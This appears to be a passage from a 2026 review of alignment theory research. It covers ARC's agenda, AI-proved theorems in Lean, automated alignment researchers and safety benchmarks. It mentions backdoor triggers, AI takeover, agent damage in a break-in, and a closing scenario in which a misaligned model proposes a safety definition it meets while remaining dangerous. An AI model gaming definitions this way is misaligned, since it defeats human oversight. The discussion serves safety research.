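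Some readers questioned the premise. One argued that current methods already fail on current systems, and that recent security incidents seemed to occur at similar rates across developers despite their different alignment approaches. By "break down", Christiano clarified, he meant that developers could no longer get competitive work from an AI without it taking over. In his view, one of the main arguments against a project like ARC is that existing methods may be good enough in principle while developers apply them badly. In that case, careful engineering would help more than a new theory.

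He has also moved towards the experimental side, and now thinks the large majority of alignment work should build scientific understanding, with a little effort reserved for fundamentally new methods. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much effort to reserve and whether ARC's problems are the right use of it.

### When AI can prove the theorems

*Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) reports that on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis and wrote the proof in Lean. So anyone can now paste into a prompt Hubinger's example of a trigger that an attacker could not produce in 2019.

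The mathematician Timothy Gowers and Yudkowsky were among those who reacted with alarm, fearing that models capable of such mathematics will soon make similar leaps in AI research and leave too little time for alignment. Snider agrees that time is short but thinks it is lucky that AI reached superhuman research ability before it could act widely and independently in the world. If so, theorists could use that ability before the danger peaks. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face makes this less reassuring, since agents can already do real damage without matching people at everything.

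AI has made some theoretical work faster. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, reports that the safety startup Resolution translated the resolution of singularities, a major theorem in geometry, into Lean. The company hopes to use it to study how the shape of a network's loss function affects what the network learns. A researcher and several AI agents wrote a 112-page plan based on the existing literature, which the agents then carried out. The work took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 in model usage, and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean.

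Experimental work is getting faster too, so theory may not gain ground relative to it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and susceptibility to jailbreaks. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results. But each of these problems already had a benchmark, and the paper distinguishes them from scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge, where success is much harder to measure.

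frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, proposes giving AI systems as many measurable safety problems as possible, including contests like ARC's, while people decide which measures matter. Theory offers similar tasks whenever someone has stated a conjecture exactly. Agents could work on Neyman's conjecture about reversible circuits, or search for a natural class of functions that is defendable against backdoors but hard to learn. They couldn't be given mechanistic anomaly detection in the same way, because nobody has turned it into a conjecture.

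Researchers who use a proof checker still have to choose which statement to prove. A checker could have exposed the error in the main theorem of the first version of prover-estimator debate, but someone had to find a definition of stability that made the theorem both true and useful. A checker would also accept a correct proof that pseudorandom functions are hard to predict from their inputs, but it would not detect that a probe has access to more than the inputs.

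ARC is hiring someone to automate its technical work as quickly as possible, but *Returning to ARC* warns that AI systems' conceptual research may remain "slop", work that scores well in the short term but is unreliable as a guide. People may also struggle to understand AI solutions in unfamiliar areas quickly enough to trust them. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves.

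In *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, David Dalrymple explains why he moved away from an agenda centred on formal verification. He no longer thinks global coordination on safe AI use is plausible, and now asks whether aligned AI systems could recognise shared ideas of the good and cooperate to defend them. He still considers verified software and the tools for producing proofs essential.

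If AI systems also propose the definitions, people face the problem of scalable oversight again. A misaligned model could propose a definition of safety that it meets while still being dangerous, along with a correct proof that it meets the definition.
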